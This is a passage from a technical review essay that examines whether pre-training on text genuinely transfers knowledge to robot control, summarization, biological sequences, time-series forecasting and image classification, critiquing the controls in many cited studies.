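Wang and colleagues then tried conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and keeps its estimates low for actions the recordings don't cover. Its network is a plain stack of two hidden layers with no attention, so it can't contain an induction circuit.

They pre-trained the network to predict the next state in an invented random world of 100 states and 100 actions, each represented by a random vector. This took about four minutes and raised the average score from 78.0 to 84.9. When they made every state and action independent of the others, the score was still 83.7.

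The second result is remarkable because of what the network learns from such data. Training minimizes the squared error

$$\sum_t \lVert f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

and the best prediction for a given state and action is the average of the states that followed them. If the next state is independent of both, that average is about the same for every input. The ideal network would give the same answer whatever its input, yet training toward this goal prepared it for control nearly as well as training on the structured world. Wang and colleagues suspected that pre-training on unrelated data makes later optimization smoother, and doubted that any useful features carry over.

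The gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Two of the 12 sets account for 70% of it, and the plain network had done badly on both despite having expert recordings to learn from. But giving the plain network the same number of extra updates didn't help, so the problem wasn't just too little training.

### Summaries after nonsense

The same question arises for language tasks, where knowledge from text should matter more. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pre-trained T5-Small to perform simple operations on documents made of random three-letter strings, such as copying the sentence that contains a keyword. They then fine-tuned the model to write summaries and scored these by their word overlap with human-written ones.

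| Pre-training | News (CNN and Daily Mail) | News (XSum) | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Operations on nonsense | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| Same operations on Wikipedia | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| T5's full pre-training on text | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

Pre-training on nonsense recovered an average of 95% of the benefit of T5's full pre-training in the first and last columns, where summaries are longer, but only 37% in the other two. Real text clearly helped there, and replacing the nonsense with Wikipedia was enough to improve the results on film reviews.

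Krishna and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to better starting weights. Their controls suggest that the network also learned to copy. Pre-training it to put shuffled nonsense sentences back in order raised the CNN and Daily Mail score to 28.6. Pre-training it to output only the sentences' numbers in the right order, without copying the sentences, gave a score of 7.2, which is worse than no pre-training. An older design with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 without pre-training and did not improve with it.

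But copying can't explain every gain. In one pre-training task, the network had to predict the second half of a random document from the first half, which is impossible. Pre-training on this task still raised the basketball score from 4.0 to 33.7. The baseline was so weak here that almost any training helped, as in Wu, Li and Liang's tests of T5-Small.

### Replacing every word

Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) scrambled the task instead of the pre-training text. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, they replaced the words in English test sets with other words, so that "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark." They then fine-tuned BERT on this scrambled English, where its knowledge of what words mean should be useless.

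BERT lost surprisingly little accuracy on scrambled tasks that require one label for the whole input. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 84% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 86% to 82% at recognizing paraphrases. It still beat an LSTM trained on normal English. A BERT with random starting weights did clearly worse on these tasks, so pre-training on English helped. On scrambled tasks that require a label for every word, such as its part of speech, pre-training brought almost no benefit.

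Kao and Lee (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* They replaced each token in a standard set of English tests with another, using the same replacement every time that token appeared.

| Task after the swap | Sentences per example | BERT | Same design from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 2 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 2 | 80.0 | 61.1 |
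| Duplicate questions | 2 | 81.2 | 69.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (large set) | 2 | 68.6 | 61.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (small set) | 2 | 60.2 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrases | 2 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| Film review sentiment | 1 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BERT did better only on tasks that compare two sentences. A word that occurs in both sentences still occurs in both after the swap, so a network that has learned to match tokens can still match them without any information about their meanings. This fits the reusable-operations view well. Matching words across sentences may not explain all of the benefit, since Wu, Liu and Potts found that pre-training also helped with predicting the sentiment of single scrambled sentences.

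### Proteins, DNA and music

Kao and Lee's main experiment is more relevant to the dispute about general knowledge, because its data aren't text. They assigned a random BERT token to each amino acid, DNA base or musical pitch, and fine-tuned the whole network. The protein tasks were to predict where in a cell a protein ends up, how stable it is and how brightly it glows. The other tasks were to classify stretches of DNA and to identify the composer of a piano piece.

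| Network | Proteins | DNA | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.4 | 85.8 | 35.7 |
| BERT with new random token vectors | 57.1 | 85.0 | 30.1 |
| Same design from scratch | 49.5 | 77.7 | 22.8 |

This is a fairer comparison than the earlier ones on proteins, since both networks have the same design and input. Kao and Lee chose the learning rate that suited the random network best on two tasks, including protein brightness. But they used that rate on every task, so the random network may have been at a disadvantage on DNA and music.

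Easier training doesn't fully explain BERT's advantage. With only 1% of the training data, both networks fitted that data almost perfectly, but BERT still did better on most of the new examples. Pre-training had biased it toward solutions that generalize, at least for these sequences.

The middle row of the table shows that BERT's learned token vectors helped even though Kao and Lee had assigned tokens to amino acids at random. Other assignments worked about as well, so the meanings of the words can't have mattered. The gain disappeared entirely with tokens that had not appeared in pre-training, so perhaps the other layers need input vectors with a size and spread similar to those in pre-training.

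Kao and Lee also pre-trained networks on other data before testing them on proteins.

| Pre-training | Average protein score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5 |
| Independent random tokens | 49.3 |
| Flat brackets | 50.3 |
| Nested brackets | 57.0 |
| Kannada, a language of southwestern India | 60.4 |

Random tokens barely helped, unlike in the control tasks, so a general improvement in starting weights can't explain the gain. Nested brackets produced about 70% of the gain that Kannada did. Most of the remaining difference came from protein stability, and brackets did slightly better than Kannada on brightness. Kao and Lee concluded that natural language may share something with proteins that hierarchy alone doesn't capture. That may be true, but they tried only a few kinds of artificial data, and a richer kind might match Kannada.

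### Whether equal gains have equal causes

A defender of language pre-training can reply that two kinds of data may produce the same gain for different reasons. Random tokens might help by correcting the scale of the weights, while Wikipedia might help by teaching the network to follow a sequence. Training a network on both would test this. If they correct the same fault, using both should help little more than using one. The experiment would need little compute, because Wang and colleagues' pre-training on the chain took about half an hour on two graphics cards.

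The defender can also object that running is too simple for richer knowledge to help. The angles and speeds of a hopper's joints at one moment contain nearly everything a controller needs, so a network has little use for memory, let alone for facts or reasoning. This is a good objection to anyone who concludes from Wang and colleagues' results that networks learn nothing more from text than from random tokens. But if richer knowledge doesn't help with running, then Reid and colleagues' gains were never good evidence of such knowledge.

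Harder tasks would make a better test. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced LaMo, which adapts a pre-trained language model to control tasks. LaMo did especially well when rewards were rare or there were few recordings to learn from, and the paper attributes its success with few recordings to the inductive bias of language models. When rewards were frequent, conservative Q-learning remained very competitive. To credit text in particular, we would need to test the same network in these conditions after pre-training it on a random chain.

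More recent work has mostly built on the language model without isolating what pre-training on text contributes. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends LaMo's approach to many tasks at once. It also uses the language model to generate extra training data, on the grounds that good starting weights alone can't make up for a shortage of recordings.

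*Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes controls. Its full system uses a pre-trained language model with a billion weights and scores about 1,290 on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 1,104 for an earlier method. The score drops to 917 when the pre-trained weights are replaced with random ones, which are kept frozen while small additions to the model are trained. But a network of only 600,000 weights, trained from scratch and paired with CLIP's pre-trained text encoder, scores 1,218. Its gain over the earlier method is 61% of the full system's gain.

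The drop to 917 is weaker support for language pre-training than it looks, because the random network also had to process the text in these tasks. Its low score could come from poor language processing, poor control or both. Testing a billion-weight network pre-trained on a random chain and paired with CLIP's text encoder would help separate these explanations.

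## Whether language pre-training helps to forecast time series

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a town's hourly electricity use. Forecasting the next values resembles predicting the next word of a text, so many researchers have tried language models for the task. They disagree about whether the training on text helps, and both sides cite large experiments.

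### How a series becomes tokens

Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, use a typical arrangement. They take the last 192 measurements, rescale them and cut them into 24 patches of 8 consecutive values. A trained matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn each patch $p_k$ into a vector of 768 numbers, the size GPT-2 expects for a word:

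$$e_k=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(Wp_k+b)$$

The 24 vectors pass through a frozen GPT-2. A small trained network adjusts the output, and a final matrix converts the last vector into forecasts for all of the next 48 time steps at once. The trained parts make up 0.16% of the weights. Attention over 24 patches takes about 1/64 of the computation needed for attention over 192 separate values.

Other researchers round each value to one of a few thousand levels and give each level its own token, so the network can predict the next value as it would predict the next word. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, wrote the measurements out as digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue the text without further training.

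### Taking the language model out

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular methods by removing the language model from each. OneFitsAll follows Lu and colleagues' method for using a frozen GPT-2. Time-LLM relates each patch to the word vectors of a frozen LLaMA before feeding the patch into the model. CALF turns each variable's whole history into one token and fine-tunes GPT-2 with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model.

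For each method, Tan and colleagues built three simpler versions. One sent the input vectors straight to the output layer. The other two replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, which started from random weights and was trained with the rest of the model. They tested each method on 13 datasets, ranging from road traffic and weather to flu cases and cash withdrawals, with two measures of error, for a total of 26 comparisons per method. A simpler version had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

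These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because each was compared with three simpler versions at once. If all four versions were equally good, one of the simpler ones would still come first about 19 or 20 times out of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference. In a direct comparison of the published averages, OneFitsAll did better without GPT-2 13 times and worse 11 times, with two ties. The evidence against LLaMA in Time-LLM is stronger, since removing it helped 16 times and hurt 9 times. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on the weather data, while the simpler versions took about two.

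Removing the language model tests whether a forecaster works as well without it, but not whether pre-training on text helped. To test the effect of pre-training, Tan and colleagues replaced the weights of CALF's GPT-2 with random ones and ran it on eight of the datasets, for 16 comparisons.

| Starting weights | Training of GPT-2 | Times with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | LoRA | 3 |
| Random | all weights | 8 |
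| Text | none (frozen) | 5 |
| Random | none (frozen) | 0 |

They concluded that pre-training on text is unnecessary for forecasting. That seems right for the networks in the first two rows, where random weights did better in nine direct comparisons and text weights in seven. But among the frozen networks, text weights did better than random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by much more than 3%. Rothermel and colleagues found the same pattern on ListOps, where pre-training on text helped a frozen GPT-2 but made no clear difference to a fully trained one.

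Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input values. This raised the error by at least 50%, so the order of the values matters, but the error generally rose no more in the versions with a language model than in those without one. The researchers inferred that the language models had no special ability to represent order. The test is weak evidence for this, because even the simplest versions have input or output layers with separate weights for different time steps, which are enough to make them sensitive to order.

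With only a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM did about as well without its language model, LLaMA, as with it, and CALF with GPT-2 came first in only 2 of 14 comparisons. *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) also provides evidence that language pre-training doesn't help. Random weights matched or beat the original language model in both Time-LLM and another method, S2IP.

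### Three replies

Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, compared different starting weights for the same network. They trained T5 networks of 60, 220 and 770 million weights on LOTSA, a public collection of time series. The networks started from random weights, from T5's weights after pre-training on text, or from the weights of Flan-T5, a version of T5 that was trained further to follow instructions. The researchers also varied the input, using single values, values combined with earlier ones, or values sorted into bins, and ran three random seeds.

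Networks that started from T5's text-trained weights had lower error on held-out data than networks that started from random weights in almost every setting. The random networks stopped improving early, while the text-trained ones were still improving when training ended. Riachi and colleagues called the remaining difference a "transfer gap" that no amount of extra data would close. They also varied the learning rate and other settings for the middle-sized network, and the text-trained weights did better in most cases.

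Flan-T5 outperforms T5 on language tasks, but its weights were a worse starting point for forecasting than T5's throughout. They were also worse than random weights for the first 6 million tokens of time series. Riachi and colleagues also suggested that text-trained networks may have done better in their study just because they had more training in total.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, objected that earlier tests were too small and too easy. They trained one GPT-2-based forecaster on 55 datasets together and held out another seven for testing. The full collection has 8 billion observations. In one design, they kept GPT-2 frozen and used attention to express each patch in terms of word vectors. In the other, they trained GPT-2 along with the input and output layers. They compared GPT-2 with its weights from language pre-training,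 GPT-2 with random weights, and a model without GPT-2.

The table counts the datasets on which text weights had the lower squared error, and gives the average change in error.

| Comparison | 10 datasets used in training | 7 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2, text against random weights | 10 (−11%) | 7 (−23%) |
| Frozen GPT-2 with text weights against no GPT-2 | 6 (−2%) | 6 (−18%) |
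| Trained GPT-2, text against random weights | 7 (−7%) | 5 (−5%) |

Qiu and colleagues concluded that pre-training on text matters most under distribution shift, when new data differ statistically from the training data. The results from the frozen networks fit this conclusion well, although one stock-market dataset contributes nearly half of the 18%. The bottom row is the fairest test of pre-training because both networks could adapt fully. In that row, the average gain was no larger on the held-out datasets.

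Qiu and colleagues found better support for their conclusion within the familiar datasets. A frozen GPT-2 did worse than no GPT-2 on the four whose statistics changed least over time. They also trained a switch that sent each patch through GPT-2 or around it. With frozen weights from text pre-training, the switch sent 14 to 21% of patches through GPT-2 on those four datasets, 59 to 73% on the other six, and 65 to 84% on the held-out ones. With random weights, it sent only 14 to 26% through GPT-2 on the held-out datasets.

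However, Qiu and colleagues also gave GPT-2 a written description of each dataset and some statistics about the series. A GPT-2 with random weights starts out unable to read English, so the weights pre-trained on text could have improved the forecasts by helping the network use the description. Forecasts were noticeably worse without the descriptions, especially on held-out data. Some of the gain from pre-training may therefore come from reading the descriptions and not from transfer to numbers.

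*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) examines how transfer to time series works. Roger, Legate and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, and sorted the values of each series into 1,024 bins. They trained the model on 152 datasets from the GiftEval forecasting benchmark, starting from either its language-pre-trained weights or random weights, with a single random seed. The table gives the error in predicting the next value after 128 gradient steps of training, measured by CRPS, which scores a whole range of predicted outcomes (lower is better).

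| Trained parts | Text weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 49.5 | 151.8 |
| Input and output layers | 59.6 | 111.6 |
| LoRA on attention | 20.1 | 154.5 |
| LoRA on attention, input and output layers | 22.5 | 50.7 |

Text weights gave a very large head start, but it didn't last. The paper's main text reports that text weights reached a lower error, while its appendix describes similar errors by step 4,096 and concludes that text weights speed up learning without changing the final solution. The early advantage was also much smaller for forecasts 64 steps ahead. When only the input and output layers were trained, the errors for these forecasts were 141.5 with text weights and 141.3 with random ones.

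For comparison, ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scored 11.9 on the next value, and Chronos 2 scored 10.9. Chronos 2 ranked first among pre-trained models on the GiftEval leaderboard in April 2026, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026). So even the best text-trained network was still a poor forecaster at step 128.

### Learning faster or ending up better

Text weights could shorten training, or they could lead to forecasts that a random start never matches. To tell these apart, let $n(\ell)$ be the amount of time series data that a network needs to bring its error down to $\ell$. Riachi and colleagues define the data saved by pre-training on text as

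$$D(\ell)=n_{\text{random}}(\ell)-n_{\text{text}}(\ell).$$

If the random network only starts slowly, it eventually reaches every error that the text-trained network does, and $D$ stays finite. If it stalls at an error of 0.50 while the text-trained network reaches 0.48, no amount of data gets the random network to 0.49, so $D$ is infinite at that error. The curves can also cross, in which case text weights help at first and hurt later.

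*Chronos* (2024) introduced the first Chronos forecasters and compared starting them from language pre-training with starting them from random weights. The forecasters are T5 networks with 20 to 710 million weights, trained for 200,000 steps on data from 28 datasets with about 84 billion observations. In the two larger sizes, the networks that started from language pre-training reduced their training error faster at first but ended with a higher error than those that started from random weights. The finished forecasters with language pre-training did about as well as three randomly initialized ones of the same size, or slightly worse.

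| Experiment | Network | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chronos* | T5 | text ahead in the larger sizes | about even, or random slightly ahead |
| Riachi and colleagues | T5 | text mostly ahead | text ahead |
| Roger and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | text far ahead | about even |

The conflict between the first two rows is the hardest to explain, because both experiments used T5 and tried bins. The difference in training data may fully explain it, but I suspect that Riachi and colleagues' random networks didn't train properly. Their larger random networks did worse than their smaller ones, whereas the randomly initialized Chronos networks improved with size. A larger network should fit a broad mixture of series at least as well as a smaller one, so getting worse with size suggests a problem with training. If so, the transfer gap is real but may be due as much to the weak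 random baseline as to pre-training on text.

A flat stretch in a learning curve is also weak evidence that learning has finished. In Roger and colleagues' runs, the random networks made almost no progress for the first 64 to 256 steps and then improved quickly. They traced the delay to the gradients. In a text-trained network, the gradients for different series pointed in similar directions from the first step, so an update that helped with one series helped with others. In a random network, the gradients were almost unrelated at first, and the updates largely canceled out. This fits the starting-weights view, and Roger and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't fully separated the effect of what the network had learned from the effect of simple statistics of its weights. A good test would be to use a random network whose weights have the same mean and spread in each layer as the text-trained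 network's, like the one Lu and colleagues used.

Whether a head start matters depends on how much data there is. Roger and colleagues' networks had trained on about 16,000 stretches of time series by step 128 and about 524,000 by step 4,096. Someone with only the smaller amount might well get better forecasts by starting from text weights, unless random weights could do as well after many passes over the same data. Someone with the larger amount would mainly save computing time. When fully fine-tuned, Qwen3 needed 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error from random weights as from text weights.

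### Why a useless language model can still benefit from text

Tan and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues mostly address different questions, though their results look contradictory. Qiu and colleagues' scores for ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, illustrate the difference. The squared error was 0.471 when a frozen GPT-2 had random weights, 0.447 when it had weights from text pre-training, and 0.438 when GPT-2 was removed. Text pre-training improved GPT-2, but the forecaster was more accurate without GPT-2. The same was true on four other datasets, one of which was held out from training.

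A frozen random network is therefore a weak control for forecasting. It scrambles the input, and the few trained layers around it have to compensate. Text weights could produce lower errors just because they scramble the input less, without adding anything useful. This also applies to Kumavat and colleagues' results, in which a frozen GPT-2 with text weights beat a random one on every dataset. The error fell from 0.401 to 0.386 on ETTh1, from 0.322 to 0.229 on a similar set with readings every 15 minutes, and from 2.050 to 1.259 on weather. Easier training could explain these gains, although Kumavat and colleagues argued that it couldn't because GPT-2 stayed frozen. The input layer still learns from gradients that pass through GPT-2, so GPT-2's weights can make training easier or harder even if they never change.

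Their scores are also uncertain, since each comes from one 48-step forecast with one random seed. Across all their tests, their method was not reliably better than repeating the value from the same point in the previous season. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports a similar advantage from pre-training on chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow quickly. Two layers of GPT-2 generally did better there than a two-layer transformer with random starting weights.

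The choice of test data explains much of the remaining disagreement. Tan and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each dataset and tested it on later values from the same source. Electricity use and traffic repeat daily and weekly, so a small network can learn most of the patterns, and a large one may overfit. Qiu and colleagues' mixture of 55 datasets is harder to fit with a few layers, and models do better on its held-out series if they have learned patterns that carry over between sources. It's quite possible that weights from language pre-training don't help a traffic forecaster for one city but give some help to a general forecaster that also has to predict wind power and stock prices.

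Even pre-training on time series doesn't always beat random weights by much. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) tested seven existing networks pre-trained on time series, using them to classify series rather than forecast them. They kept the networks frozen and compared each with five copies that had random weights. Pre-training raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, but after correction for multiple tests the gain was statistically significant for only one of the seven networks. ROCKET, an older method that uses random filters and no pre-training, scored 75.4% on the datasets that all the methods could handle, compared with 73.1% for the best pre-trained network. If pre-training on time series adds so little to classification, a gain of a few percent from pre-training on text would be unremarkable, and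 a small test could easily miss it.

### What a gain would show about knowledge

If better experiments confirmed that weights pre-trained on text improve the final forecasts, the reason might be that the model learned from text how sales, storms or traffic behave. But if the model could readily use that knowledge, it should also help when the model receives the measurements as ordinary text.

Roger and colleagues prompted Qwen3-0.6B to forecast without any fine-tuning. Its error was 213.5, worse than every network they had trained for 128 steps, including the randomly initialized ones. A few wildly wrong answers probably account for part of this error. On a percentage measure that limits how much any one error can count, the prompted model scored 0.563, only slightly worse than the fully trained, randomly initialized network at 0.532. The best text-trained network scored 0.168 after the same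 128 steps. Kumavat and colleagues also found that GPT-2 did about ten times worse on ETTh1 with numbers as text than with patches. These models needed training on time series before they could use whatever they had learned from text to forecast.

Both models are small, and larger ones have done better. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 could match or beat models built for forecasting. They attributed this to the models' bias toward simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with regular seasonal patterns, rather than to knowledge of the world. GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens. If forecasting depended mainly on general knowledge or reasoning, GPT-4 would probably have done better, since it has more of both.

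Roger and colleagues reached a similar view of their own results, describing the transfer as "geometric rather than semantic." They ran Wikipedia text through a frozen Qwen3 and trained a linear formula to turn its internal vectors into one number per token. The resulting curves resembled real time series. Those from 1,920 passages matched 686 different series, compared with 54 when the network had random weights and 4 when it had weights trained on text but received random tokens. This shows that text produces varied, structured movement in a trained language model's internal vectors. But the formula has 28,672 weights and was trained to produce curves that looked like real series, so the resemblance alone isn't very surprising.

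They then tested whether these curves could forecast real series. Given the first half of a series, they found the Wikipedia curve that matched it best and used the rest of that curve as the prediction. The average squared error was 16% lower than when repeating the last value. However, the Wikipedia curve did better in only 37% of cases, so the lower average comes from large improvements in some of them.

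Some forecasts require knowledge of the world. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point to policy announcements and outbreak reports, which can change the outlook before any effect appears in the data. A language model can read such reports, but that is a language task, so success at it wouldn't show transfer to an unrelated one. Forecasting models also may not use the text they are given. *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) examines models that combine text with numbers and finds that emptying, shuffling or swapping the text barely changes their average error.

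None of the studies that compared weights pre-trained on text with random weights included a network pre-trained on meaningless data, although pre-training on random chains had already matched pre-training on Wikipedia for robot control. Time series would suit such a test well, because simple programs can generate trends, cycles and sudden jumps. *Chronos* includes something close to this test, in which a T5 network trained only on artificial series that a program made by randomly combining trends, cycles and smooth variation. The network forecast real data better than several established methods.

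## Whether language pre-training helps with images

Text contains a lot of information about how things look, such as that bananas are yellow and that forks lie beside plates, so a language model could bring useful knowledge to a vision task. But a gain on images might instead occur because weights trained on text are a good starting point for training a vision network, as they seem to be for some tasks that text hardly describes.

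### GPT-2 and LLaMA as image classifiers

In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) trained two networks on photographs, a GPT-2 with 355 million weights and a LLaMA 3.2 with a billion, starting from either random or text-trained weights. They cut the photographs into patches and fed them through a new input layer. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

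| Network | Starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | random | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2 | text | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | random | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | text | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Models that started from text-trained weights did better than those that started from random weights in every comparison. LLaMA gained 10 and 15 points on the CIFAR datasets, but much of that gain probably comes from its random version training badly. That version did much worse than the random GPT-2, which is about a third of its size, and the text-trained LLaMA beats the random GPT-2 by only 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. Luo and Shen used the same learning rate for both starts, and Rothermel and colleagues had found that the choice of learning rate can reverse which start does better.

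Luo and Shen also tried a Chronos network, which had been trained on time series. It scored 88.2% on CIFAR-10, 58.1% on CIFAR-100 and 79.7% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The text-trained GPT-2 scored 87.1%, 60.4% and 76.2%. GPT-2 was more accurate on the training images and the CIFAR-100 test, while Chronos did better on the other two test sets. Luo and Shen concluded that language gives the better start, but the two networks differ in design, so the comparison can't show whether text or time series is better for pre-training. Time series such as electricity readings contain nothing about what cats or trucks look like, so a network evidently doesn't need such facts to get a comparable score.

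### Adding a stage with random labels

Luo and Shen then added a stage between text pre-training and the real image task. They gave photographs random labels and trained GPT-2 to reproduce the labels. Maennel and colleagues had found that networks can learn something about the structure of images this way. To test what GPT-2 had learned, Luo and Shen trained a linear classifier on its output, using real labels.

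| Before the linear classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No random-label stage | 62.7% | 35.0% |
| Random labels, starting from random weights | 74.2% | 49.1% |
| Random labels, starting from text weights | 82.3% | 56.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the random-label stage adds 11.5 points, and starting from text weights adds another 8.1. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 14.1 and 7.2. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on language. The table has no row for text weights without the random-label stage, so it doesn't show whether text helps by itself or mainly makes the random-label stage work better.

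The paper's most dramatic figures need more caution. In one CIFAR-10 test, text weights raised the share of random labels the network memorized from 34.2% to 93.9%. This indicates that text weights make a large network much easier to train, but it doesn't measure object recognition, because the labels had no connection to what was in the pictures.

Weights from language pre-training also helped with finding and outlining objects. When Luo and Shen copied GPT-2's weights into the transformer part of an object detector, its score rose from 36.2 to 38.3 out of 100. These results make the starting-point claim more credible, but here too, language pre-training was compared only with random weights.

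### A frozen language layer in a vision network

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used only the last layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. They froze this layer and attached it to the end of a Vision Transformer. Two trained linear layers converted the vectors to the size LLaMA uses and back. They then trained the vision network from scratch on ImageNet.

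The LLaMA layer raised accuracy from 80.1% to 80.7% in a small Vision Transformer and from 80.6% to 81.7% in a larger one. On a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the larger network's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 26.9%. The layer also helped a little with recognizing actions in videos and predicting vehicles' paths.

The two linear layers add trainable weights, so Pang and colleagues tested the small network with those layers but without LLaMA. It scored 80.4%, so the linear layers alone produced half of the gain. They concluded that LLaMA's weights are crucial for the improvement, which is too strong. The remaining 0.3 points amount to about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, a difference that chance variation between training runs could explain. The test also can't distinguish the effect of LLaMA's training on text from the effect of adding any frozen transformer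 layer. Testing a frozen layer with random weights would distinguish the two.

Pang and colleagues found that accuracy varied considerably between layers of the same size taken from different depths of LLaMA, so the particular weights seem to matter. They proposed that the frozen layer acts as a filter, strengthening the image patches that show the object. In support, they found that the most active patches overlapped more with the object's outline than those in a plain Vision Transformer. If they are right, the layer contributes a simple operation, since a filter can pick out relevant patches without information about what particular objects look like.

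Luo and Shen later ran a related test with GPT-2. They trained only the first five of its 24 layers on real labels and froze the rest as they were after training on text. The network scored 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 59.7% on CIFAR-100, about as well as a GPT-2 trained from scratch. They took this as a sign that the frozen layers were useful for vision. But each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the frozen layers might mostly have passed along what the first five had computed. Random weights in the last 19 layers would have been a good control here too.

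### Nested brackets before photographs

If weights from training on text help because they are a good starting point, data with no meaning might help as well. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Vision Transformers to fill in missing closing brackets in nested sequences such as `( [ ] )`. They gave each kind of bracket a fixed random vector in place of an image patch. After this short stage, they threw away the bracket vectors and trained the whole network on photographs.

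| Before training on photographs | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Attention weights set by Trockman and Kolter's formula | 78.7% | 92.9% | 70.7% |
| Pictures of fractals | 78.1% | 89.0% | 64.6% |
| Nested brackets | 79.2% | 92.8% | 72.0% |

Pre-training on brackets raised accuracy by 1.7, 1.5 and 3.5 points. Pre-training on text had raised GPT-2's accuracy on the same three datasets by 2.3, 1.1 and 2.4 points. The networks and training recipes differ, but the bracket-trained networks started from stronger baselines, which usually makes gains harder. So a gain as large as GPT-2's doesn't require text or knowledge of how things look.

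The fractals did worse than the brackets even though fractals are pictures. The comparison may understate the fractals' value, because their designers meant them to replace photographs entirely, not to serve as a brief first stage of training.

Shinnick and colleagues used several controls on CIFAR-100 to find out what the network had gained from brackets. Shuffling the brackets in each sequence removed the whole benefit and left accuracy at 67.2%. When they kept the sequences intact but shuffled the trained weights within each layer, accuracy was 69.5%, so the scale of the weights explains less than a third of the gain. Most of the gain came from the last four layers, which alone brought accuracy to 71.7%. This is surprising because image networks usually transfer best from their early layers, which detect simple features such as edges.

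Pre-training on copying random strings, the operation closest to an induction circuit, lowered accuracy to 66.4%. Shinnick and colleagues inferred that nesting prepares a network for images. But nobody has identified the operation involved, and brackets that cross freely also helped somewhat (70.1%). Trockman and Kolter's formula, which contains no nesting, produced almost two-thirds of the gain from brackets.

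Shinnick and colleagues also equated the bracket stage with 28% of the ImageNet data. When brackets made up 1% of the original training budget, the network matched the baseline's accuracy with about 108 million fewer image presentations. But ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training images, and the baseline went through them about 300 times. The brackets therefore reduced the number of repetitions, and the experiment doesn't show that the network could learn from fewer photographs.

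### Which text helps a model answer questions about pictures

To find out what in the text matters for vision, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, varied the text and kept the later visual training the same. Each model went through these steps:

1. A language model with 3 billion weights learned from 30 billion tokens of a chosen mixture of text.
2. The researchers connected it to an image encoder, a separate network already trained on captioned pictures, and used a million captioned images to train the connection.
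3. They fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which included a picture.
4. They averaged its accuracy on 16 tests that ask questions about pictures.

They used another language model to sort the text. "Reasoning" text included code, mathematics and science, while "visual" text named visible things or described their appearance and position. The table gives the average score for some of the mixtures, with other text making up the rest of each.

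| Reasoning text | 5% visual text | 10% visual text | 15% visual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 85% | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.8 |

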